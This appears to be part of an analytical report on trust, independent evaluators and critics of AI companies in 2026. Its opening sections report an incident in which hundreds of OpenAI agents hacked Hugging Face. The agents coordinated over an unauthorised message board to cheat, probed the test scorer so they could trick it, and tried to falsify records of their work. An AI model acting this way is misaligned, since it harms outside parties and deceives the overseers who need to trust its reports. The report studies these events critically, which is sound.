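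OpenAI published its diagnosis on 26 August, blaming the agents' tendency to cheat for rewards, keep trying instead of giving up, communicate without authorisation and adopt one another's goals. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, 93% were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that OpenAI's models had never solved. OpenAI acknowledged that early warnings should have led it to act sooner and that "this incident should never have occurred", which comes close to an apology. The account mentions no compensation for Hugging Face and no change of leadership.

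On the whole this was a competence lapse, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that admitting fault is the better response to those. But part of the diagnosis suggests carelessness more than inability. OpenAI had run these tests without many of the safeguards that apply to its customers' models. It later found that the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same test, so it already had much of the remedy. California, which sued the company in November, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

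After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's own to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). He reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Agents also tried to falsify records of what they had done, although they rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

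These findings made OpenAI look worse. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously thought only one or two agents were involved. A company that wanted only to look good would have been less likely to invite people who could find this out. The invitation brought OpenAI some embarrassment and used its staff time and computing power, but OpenAI did not pay the investigators.

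But the investigation could verify only part of OpenAI's account. It covered mainly 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier warning signs and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. Three investigators spent six days on site, according to the opening of METR's report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact the report, though METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators could not run new experiments on the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

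METR had asked for more than this in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted independent researchers to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training had produced those motives, or at least to review such investigations. In August, METR's team studied why the agents attacked, but OpenAI supplied the account of how training had contributed. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to improve them, so nobody outside the company had checked either.

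In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The pauses were partly regulation, because they gave engineers time to fix the containment, and partly penance, because they delayed valuable research.

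OpenAI wrote that its security work had brought "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. It had another reason to stop training, since it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. A company that cared only about its own security might also have paused for two weeks. Outsiders can't observe training directly, so they have to take the company's word that it stopped.

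In November, OpenAI disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause shows that the company was willing to stop again over what seems to have been a much smaller breach, but its containment had also failed again within weeks of the August reforms. Gillespie and Dietz note that trust is much harder to repair after repeated violations.

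**Containment and halt rules.** In August OpenAI began to separate risky work more strictly from the internet and its other systems. It also required automated monitoring whenever it trained or evaluated its stronger models with tools. After an alert of the most serious kind, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By November, frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These rules are what Dirks and colleagues call regulation, and their burden is easier to estimate than that of the pauses. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

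An outsider cannot tell from a published rule whether staff follow it when they are tired. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But during its investigation, the company improved its monitoring specifically to detect the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the current monitor includes those improvements, its success on the July records is weak evidence that it would catch a new kind of behaviour.

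In November OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This is regulation too, and it takes time and may delay releases. The reviews could also serve as Gillespie and Dietz's fourth stage if OpenAI uses them to find out whether its reforms have worked. Outsiders can judge a safety case only if they can read it and test the evidence. Even if a reviewer inside the company is excellent, the public would have to trust the company to listen to that reviewer when a rival was about to release a better model.

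**Access for evaluators.** In September OpenAI and Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and to let them publish their findings without editorial control, apart from limited redactions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* welcomes the promise but also calls for enforceable standards and independent funding. Evaluator access is the measure closest to Nakayachi and Watabe's voluntary monitoring, but the committee in their story could trigger a factory's closure, while the evaluators can only publish what they find.

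OpenAI could easily promise evaluators access, but keeping the promise could hurt the company, since evaluators might publish something embarrassing just before a product launch. The promise is also the easiest of OpenAI's measures to verify, because evaluators know whether they have received the access and can complain in public if they have not. They could also check the other measures, for example by confirming that OpenAI pauses work after serious alerts.

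### Whether anyone trusted OpenAI more

Nobody seems to have measured critics' or regulators' trust in OpenAI before and after these steps, so the evidence is what people said and did. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader was glad that OpenAI had allowed the investigation but thought it far too small and narrow. Another praised the investigators but wrote that nobody should call the report truly independent, because OpenAI controlled their access. A third found it much better than a report from the company alone and hoped for more thorough ones. People who comment on such a forum are not typical critics, but even those who welcomed the report mostly asked for stronger checks, and none of the three said they now trusted OpenAI to contain its models.

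California's lawsuit suggests that at least one government wasn't reassured, though a state can sue over past harm even if it believes the company has since improved.

A reasonable critic could trust OpenAI's incident reports a little more than before July, but its ability to isolate a powerful model considerably less. OpenAI's conduct after the break-in is moderate evidence that it will disclose a serious incident that another company already knows about, and will let outsiders see some of the unflattering details. That conduct is weaker evidence that OpenAI would disclose an incident nobody else had noticed, because Hugging Face had already gone public. The break-in itself was strong evidence that OpenAI's containment was weak, and the September failure added to that evidence.

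### Whether binding rules repair trust or replace it

If a law required AI companies to test hacking models only on computers with no connection to the outside world, and competent inspectors enforced it, outsiders could worry less about another break-in without having to judge OpenAI's honesty or skill. Some people conclude that binding rules make trust unnecessary rather than repair it.

Gillespie and Dietz explain that when a government imposes rules on a company, people may think the company obeys only to avoid punishment and will look for ways around the rules. Experiments partly support this explanation. Monitoring introduced under pressure did not improve anyone's opinion of a fast-food chain. When a partner had left his wallet because he was told to, he received less money once he had it back.

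Accepting a rule can itself be evidence that a company is trustworthy. Raub (2004) analyses what happens when someone pledges a bond that they will lose if they abuse another person's trust. The bond makes abuse less attractive and can compensate the victim. It can also be a sign that the person is trustworthy, since someone who expects to behave well has less reason to fear losing it. An AI company that asked for strict inspections before anyone demanded them would be pledging such a bond. If a loophole later freed it from the inspections and it still followed the old rules, that would be even better evidence.

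OpenAI's offers are harder to interpret. No law forced it to invite METR or promise evaluators access, but it did both after a public disaster, when it could expect governments to demand more. Its critics can reasonably place these offers between the voluntary and the imposed monitoring in the experiments.

Where a mistake could be catastrophic, replacing trust with enforceable rules is a good outcome, even if nobody thinks better of the company. The students were just as willing to eat at the restaurant when it had accepted inspections reluctantly. But rules cover only foreseen dangers, and OpenAI had tested its isolation before the agents found a way around it. The company's staff will probably see the next surprise first, and outsiders will still need to trust them to stop the work and report it.

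## Whether outside evaluators are independent

When an outside evaluator checks an AI company's claims, the public relies less on the company's word and more on the evaluator's. An evaluator is independent to the extent that the company cannot influence its findings. To judge this, it helps to know who pays the evaluator, who grants it access, who decides what it publishes, and who may hire its staff afterwards. Hiring matters because people may be lenient toward a company they hope to join.

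An evaluator's actual independence can differ from its perceived independence, since one with close ties to a company may still report honestly and one with no ties may be too timid to criticise anyone. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a test of perceived independence from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Staff should write down every potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the assessment materially less. To judge actual independence, outsiders have to look at what the evaluator publishes, especially findings the company would have preferred to keep quiet.

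### METR and Transluce

METR has had staff inside Anthropic since October 2026. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, agreed to a six-week pilot at OpenAI starting in early December, and described the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table applies the four questions to both arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
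| Who pays? | Donors. METR takes no cash from AI companies but uses their models free. | OpenAI pays no fee but covers computing, devices and workspace. |
| Who grants access? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the staff |
| Who decides what to publish? | METR, but Anthropic may redact non-public information. | Transluce, but OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private. |
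| Who hires whom? | One METR assessor was discussing a job with Anthropic. | A co-author of an earlier Transluce report on an OpenAI model had consulted for OpenAI. |

METR is stricter about money than some evaluators. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described an earlier rule that allowed lab employees other than senior decision-makers to donate as long as they supplied less than half of METR's funding. METR's *Updates* page reports about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, so it can evidently operate without the companies' money. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists xAI and Anthropic among its past clients.

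Sceptics think METR's ties to the industry go beyond cash. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. Gyges points out that free use of models is worth a lot of money, since AI companies sell that use. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

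Gyges also traces METR's funding. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received money from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to head Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic. METR has mostly cut its ties to Coefficient Giving, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. Bak-Coleman finds the same pattern across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

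These ties damage METR's perceived independence. Olson reports that industry sceptics think METR's links to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors. It is less clear whether the ties bias METR's findings. On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. The review agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR had also embarrassed OpenAI in August with its findings on the Hugging Face break-in.

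An evaluator that wanted to please its hosts would probably have avoided both findings, so they are moderate evidence that METR reports what it sees. But *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism. Someone who thinks METR and Anthropic share an exaggerated fear of AI will not be reassured, because they will attribute an alarming report to that fear even if the report harms the company.

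The talks about jobs at Anthropic are harder to defend than the social ties. METR disclosed the talks in its November assessment of the company, where Bak-Coleman (2026) found them for *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. But a reader who learns that an assessor wanted a job at the company can't tell how much to discount the assessment. Bak-Coleman also notes that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist of conflicts did not mention his old job because it was limited to staff who worked for the company at the time.

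### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) presents good evidence on what makes auditors honest, from a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who was supposed to measure their emissions three times a year. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

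The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants into a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the back-checks earned more.

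Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to file such a reading. The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants that had not chosen or paid them. The false reports therefore seem to be explained more by the firms' incentives than by their characters. Gujarat's existing rules had not kept auditors honest, even though the regulator could strip a dishonest auditor of its licence and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though they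 have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI evaluation differs from their case. METR's donors presumably want accurate reports, whereas the customers of Gujarat's auditors wanted flattering ones. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to see anything inside the company, and Anthropic can decline to invite it back. The need for access could therefore reward AI evaluators for a reputation for leniency, as fees did for the auditors.

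Back-checks, in which a second team repeats the first team's work, would also be harder for AI. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model would deceive its developers. A second team could still repeat the more mechanical parts of an assessment, such as running a test or searching the same records. Randomly assigning evaluators to developers would require more evaluators than now exist.

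The largest difference is in enforcement after the report. Plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could fine them or cut off their electricity. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, including a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find.

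### What happened to employee-level access

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day. Both pledges allowed only limited redactions.

Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR had not asked for this comparison and had earlier written in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it did not intend to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

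Anthropic was the first to deliver, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's employee-like access had begun. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. It is paying for that work, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

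Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can redact much of the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason. METR had the right to reveal that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it shows.

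Even so, outsiders learned only through METR's access that Anthropic estimated AI was close to doubling the speed of its research. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This was not false, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR read a private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

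OpenAI has delivered less. On 16 November it announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Results about internal-only models cannot be published, which is a serious limit because the public has no other way to learn about those models. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

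Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

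Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI ran the pilot voluntarily but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, because the pilot, though useful, is much narrower than what Altman promised. OpenAI may still keep the pledge in a later phase.

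### Ways to make evaluators more independent

The Council on Foreign Relations article that welcomed the September promises also proposes that AI companies fund a separate non-profit grantmaker, which would pay the evaluators. This resembles Gujarat's central fund. It would help most with arrangements like Accenture's. It would help least with METR, because METR's critics object more to its donors than to its customers, and they would want to know who sat on the grantmaker's board. The grantmaker also could not give evaluators access to a company.

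Disclosing the terms of each assessment is easier, and METR, Apollo and Transluce already do much of this. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, gives evaluators a checklist, but Bak-Coleman shows that its question about employment does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. Evaluators could immediately adopt the rule used by the scientific journal *PNAS*, which asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

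A cooling-off rule makes assessors wait before they join a company they have assessed. This directly addresses the incentive to favour a future employer, whereas disclosure only warns readers about it. OpenAI's protocols for its pilot include cool-off periods. Such a rule could make recruiting harder, because evaluators already struggle to compete with AI companies' pay and some recruits may see a stint at METR as a route to a better-paid job.

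Readers also can't easily tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, a problem that grading audits would solve. AVERI, an auditing institute that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has defined four AI Assurance Levels. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes these levels and an Illinois law that AVERI endorsed. From 2028, the law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, Illinois will be repeating the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The state could improve on it by assigning the auditors itself and having a second team repeat a sample of their work.

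Government testers don't need a company's money, and they don't need its goodwill if the law gives them a right of access. But people then have to trust the government. The Trump administration has kept its framework for testing AI models secret. Hashim argues in *A secret AI framework won't work* that outside experts should be able to scrutinise the framework and check whether officials follow it.

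Of these remedies, the Gujarat experiment most clearly supports taking the choice of evaluator away from the company and checking the evaluator's work. The AI industry has done more about payment and disclosure, which are easier to arrange, but OpenAI supports a bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. Such a legal duty would make it harder for a developer to remove a critical evaluator, particularly if someone else chose the replacement.

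### The argument from skill

Defenders of today's evaluators can argue, with good reason, that hardly anyone without ties to the AI companies knows how to test their models. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. An ordinary auditing firm might have found nothing and reported that all was well, which would have been worse than no audit.

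An evaluator can use the knowledge of people with ties to a developer without letting them decide the outcome. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines, a panel member with a relevant financial tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, a former OpenAI researcher could explain how OpenAI's training works while colleagues without recent ties write the conclusions. Some of the work also takes less specialised skill. For example, checking whether a company stopped a training run on the day it said it did mostly requires getting access to the records and reading them carefully.

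The need for skill is therefore a fair reason to hire former lab employees, but not to let someone assess a company while discussing a job there. That person can postpone the talks or leave the assessment to a colleague.

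## Trust between companies and their critics

Most critics of AI companies, unlike outside evaluators, have no written agreement on what they may see and publish. They depend on the companies for information, such as test results and the reasons behind a decision, and they need to be able to publish criticism without losing a grant or facing an expensive legal fight. Companies need critics to keep confidences and to state their claims fairly, because an exaggerated accusation can drive away recruits and customers even if it later proves wrong.

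A company that fears leaks will share fewer drafts, so its critics have to guess what the rest contain. Critics will speak anonymously if they fear reprisals, which makes their claims harder to check.

### The dispute over Mikhail Samin's post

In November 2025, the AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin published a post on LessWrong that called Anthropic untrustworthy. He wrote it mainly for the company's employees and people thinking of joining. His evidence included the secret exit agreements, lobbying against safety laws, changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and private assurances that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

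Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed there was evidence of "various shady things" and that someone should collect it in one place. But he thought Samin's post seemed aimed more at lowering trust in Anthropic than at understanding the company. He learned little from the word "untrustworthy", because Samin had not said whether he was comparing Anthropic with other AI companies, companies in general or people in general. Ngo thinks a good critic names a standard of behaviour and compares companies against it. He also wanted Samin to separate what he knew from what he inferred, and to consider how often honest leaders have to change their minds.

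Samin replied that a system can have many parts and still be untrustworthy as a whole. He asked Ngo to point out particular errors and offered to correct them. He wanted Anthropic's staff to look at all the facts together and ask how likely those facts would be if the company's leaders were honest with staff, and how likely they would be if the leaders cared more about winning the race.

Answering those questions means estimating a likelihood ratio, which is a sensible way to weigh the evidence, but the ratio depends on which explanations one compares. Another reader found it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders were coordinating to deceive their staff. Well-meaning leaders who drop commitments when competition makes them hard to keep would produce much of the same evidence.

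Several readers thought the violated statements were enough evidence on their own. One wrote that Anthropic had made explicit statements and then violated them, and that guessing at anyone's intentions didn't help predict whether it would keep its next commitment. Another was frustrated that people gave company leaders the benefit of the doubt at all, and thought nobody should take any company's statements at face value.

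These readers and Ngo were partly answering different questions. You can tell whether Anthropic broke its word just by comparing its statement with what it did afterwards. Someone choosing between a job at Anthropic and one at OpenAI needs the comparison Ngo asked for, and also needs to know how many commitments Anthropic kept. Five broken commitments would be alarming if Anthropic had made ten, but much less so if it had made 200, unless those five were the most important ones.

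The argument also became personal. Ngo wondered whether Samin's suspicion of powerful institutions came from his being Russian, and Samin objected that attacks based on ethnic origin were unacceptable. The speculation had no bearing on whether the charges were true. Ngo admitted that his comment fell short of his own standard in some ways, but said he held posts with strong headline claims to a higher standard.

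### What makes a charge of untrustworthiness testable

A charge is testable if the critic specifies what the company said, what it did and which standard it failed to meet. The critic should also be able to say what evidence would count against the charge. The table applies these criteria to four of Samin's claims. Ngo had complained about the inferences in the last three.

| Samin's claim | What outsiders can check | What remains an inference |
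| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic removed a commitment to plan its finances for a pause, without announcing it | The old and new policies and the published lists of changes | That it hoped nobody would notice |
| Co-founder Jack Clark made a false statement about a New York bill | His statement and the text of the bill | That he knew it was false |
| Anthropic is now about as focused on selling products as OpenAI | Very little, since the companies hold the figures on staff and computing power | Most of the claim |
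| Anthropic behaves better than its rivals only to look good to its own staff | Nothing | All of it |

The bill was the RAISE Act, which set safety rules for the most advanced models. Clark wrote that its fines posed "a real risk to smaller companies". Samin called this false because the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power. Few of Clark's readers would have taken "smaller companies" to mean start-ups spending that much, though they could be called small next to Google. Samin added that Clark would have known the facts. That is a reasonable inference about someone who speaks for a company on policy, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the statement was misleading.

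The last claim in the table is the weakest because it explains away any good behaviour in advance.

Ngo conceded that his standard makes criticism harder. It could also protect companies unfairly, because they hold most of the records needed to confirm critics' inferences. Critics shouldn't have to prove a motive before they report a broken promise. They can label the motive as a guess and let the company answer.

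Confidential evidence is harder to handle. Samin said that several people had shown him misleading private messages from Clark. An Anthropic employee answered that some of the post's sources had lied about the company before, and that a lot of non-public information pointed the other way. Outsiders can't test either statement. One reader complained that the employee was only asking people to defer to his or her judgement, but readers also have to defer to Samin about messages he hasn't published. Samin and the employee could each show their material to a journalist both sides trust, who could report whether it matches their descriptions.

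People also disagree about how high a standard AI companies should meet. An OpenAI employee thought many criticisms of both companies rested on naive views of the world. Another reader replied that a firm in financial auditing or many safety-critical industries can quickly go bankrupt if it loses its reputation for care and honesty. Companies can evidently meet a high standard when their customers insist on it, so the AI industry's lower standard reflects its incentives and is no reason to stop criticising it.

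### How companies treat their critics

In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his home at dinner time. In it, OpenAI requested his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had been campaigning for SB 53, the California safety law, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating.

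Kwon's explanation is a fair reason to ask Encode whether Musk had paid it, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state law or pursued groups that had taken no part in the case. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not look good, and that he might be risking his career by saying so. Even a charity with nothing to hide has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, so other small groups may decide to criticise less. Outsiders would then learn less from these groups' silence, as they did from the silence of former employees who had signed exit agreements.

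*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* suggests that the industry's attempts to fight back may be a sign that safety groups are having an effect. That may be right, but these attempts are poor evidence that the groups are correct, because companies resist effective criticism whether or not it is accurate.

AI companies and their investors also spend money on elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes super PACs, political groups that can spend without limit, which Silicon Valley backs to minimise restrictions on the industry. One of them, Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic has funded an opposing group, Public First Action,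 which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

Election spending is legal, and both sides do it, but it gives politicians a reason to be careful about criticising companies that can pay for their opponents' advertisements. The spending doesn't always work. The Center for AI Safety's pro-regulation *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that candidates who backed regulation did well in the November 2026 midterm elections.

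Anthropic was much friendlier to Calvin in October 2026 than OpenAI had been, though the comparison is not quite fair, since Encode had not supported a lawsuit against Anthropic. When Calvin listed nine reasons to doubt the company, Dario Amodei thanked him and wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine better. One was a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration, more than any misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. The company later backed away from that letter.

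Thanking a critic takes little effort, so changes made after criticism are better evidence that a company takes it seriously. Another of the three was Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which leaked that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was responding to particular complaints without seeing what was wrong with the bill as a whole. Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices, and the public saw it only because someone leaked it. The company would give critics more reason to trust it if it asked for their objections before sending the next draft to Congress. In return, critics would have to keep that draft confidential while they discussed it.

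### How far to believe the critics

Critics of AI companies have interests too, and many of them depend on the same few donors. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving recommends where roughly a third of AI safety funding goes, according to the blog post *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. AI safety also has none of the safeguards, according to the post, that medical research has for cases where a drug company pays for the evaluation of its own drugs, such as required disclosures and independent review boards.

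Oliver Habryka of LessWrong has argued that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, when it was called Open Philanthropy, avoided funding people who might embarrass it. In his view, a grantee could safely mix praise and criticism of Anthropic, but took a slight risk by saying that the company was harmful and should stop. Habryka called his account speculative. He also has a stake in the issue, because he says his own organisation can't get funding from Coefficient Giving.

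If he is right, Anthropic's critics are harsher about it in private than in public. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has reportedly said, similarly, that some groups privately supported the MisAnthropic Statement but were afraid to sign it. Shared funding makes this plausible, but nobody can check the claim while the groups are anonymous, and an organiser has a reason to believe that support is wider than the signatures show. An anonymous survey of safety groups, run by someone else, would be better evidence.

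Some critics and their donors have also invested in the companies. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, says his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that people can fairly criticise this, but argues that Anthropic's founders would have found the money elsewhere. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans and feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

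A person's ties don't show which side they will favour. A suspicious reader might think the Future of Life Institute's safety index ranked Anthropic first because Tallinn co-founded the institute, but the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, which if anything gave him a reason to welcome an attack on OpenAI's rival. Friendships may matter more than money because people rarely disclose them, though Ngo did mention that he was friends with people Samin had criticised in earlier posts.

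Hendrycks advises xAI, which competes with Anthropic. The blog profile *The Prophet from Missouri* (2025) reports that critics see this as a conflict of interest. It calls him a paid adviser, although he took the role for a salary of one dollar and no shares. His tie to xAI is irrelevant to whether Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, because anyone can check that by comparing the old and new policies. It is more relevant to the decision to single out Anthropic when several companies are racing.

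The Center for AI Safety also gave two different impressions of its own role in the MisAnthropic Statement. In its press release of 18 November, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it said it had "joined a rare coalition" in signing. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in the centre's newsletter that it had led the statement. Both can be literally true, but someone who read only the release would have thought the centre was one supporter among many. The lapse is minor, and the centre itself corrected the impression, but it resembles the gap between image and conduct that the signatories accuse Anthropic of.

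The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that safety groups have been signing up online content creators to warn about AI. If viewers don't know about such an arrangement, they may mistake a campaign for many people's independent opinions. Groups that demand candour from AI companies should make sure their creators disclose the arrangement.

### Employees who disagree in public

Employees can pass information between a company and its critics and help the two sides trust each other, because they belong partly to both groups. They know more than outsiders, and many of them share the critics' fears.

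In July 2026, staff from several AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI development. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, wrote in his newsletter that about 1,337 people had signed. Axios took the letter as a sign that people across the leading companies increasingly shared Anthropic's main worry, that AI is moving faster than anyone can safely control (*Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026).

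The letter is good evidence that the worry is not just one company's marketing, but weaker evidence that the signatories would oppose their own employers. They asked for help slowing the whole industry, which their companies could support without falling behind, and Amodei called for something similar in September.

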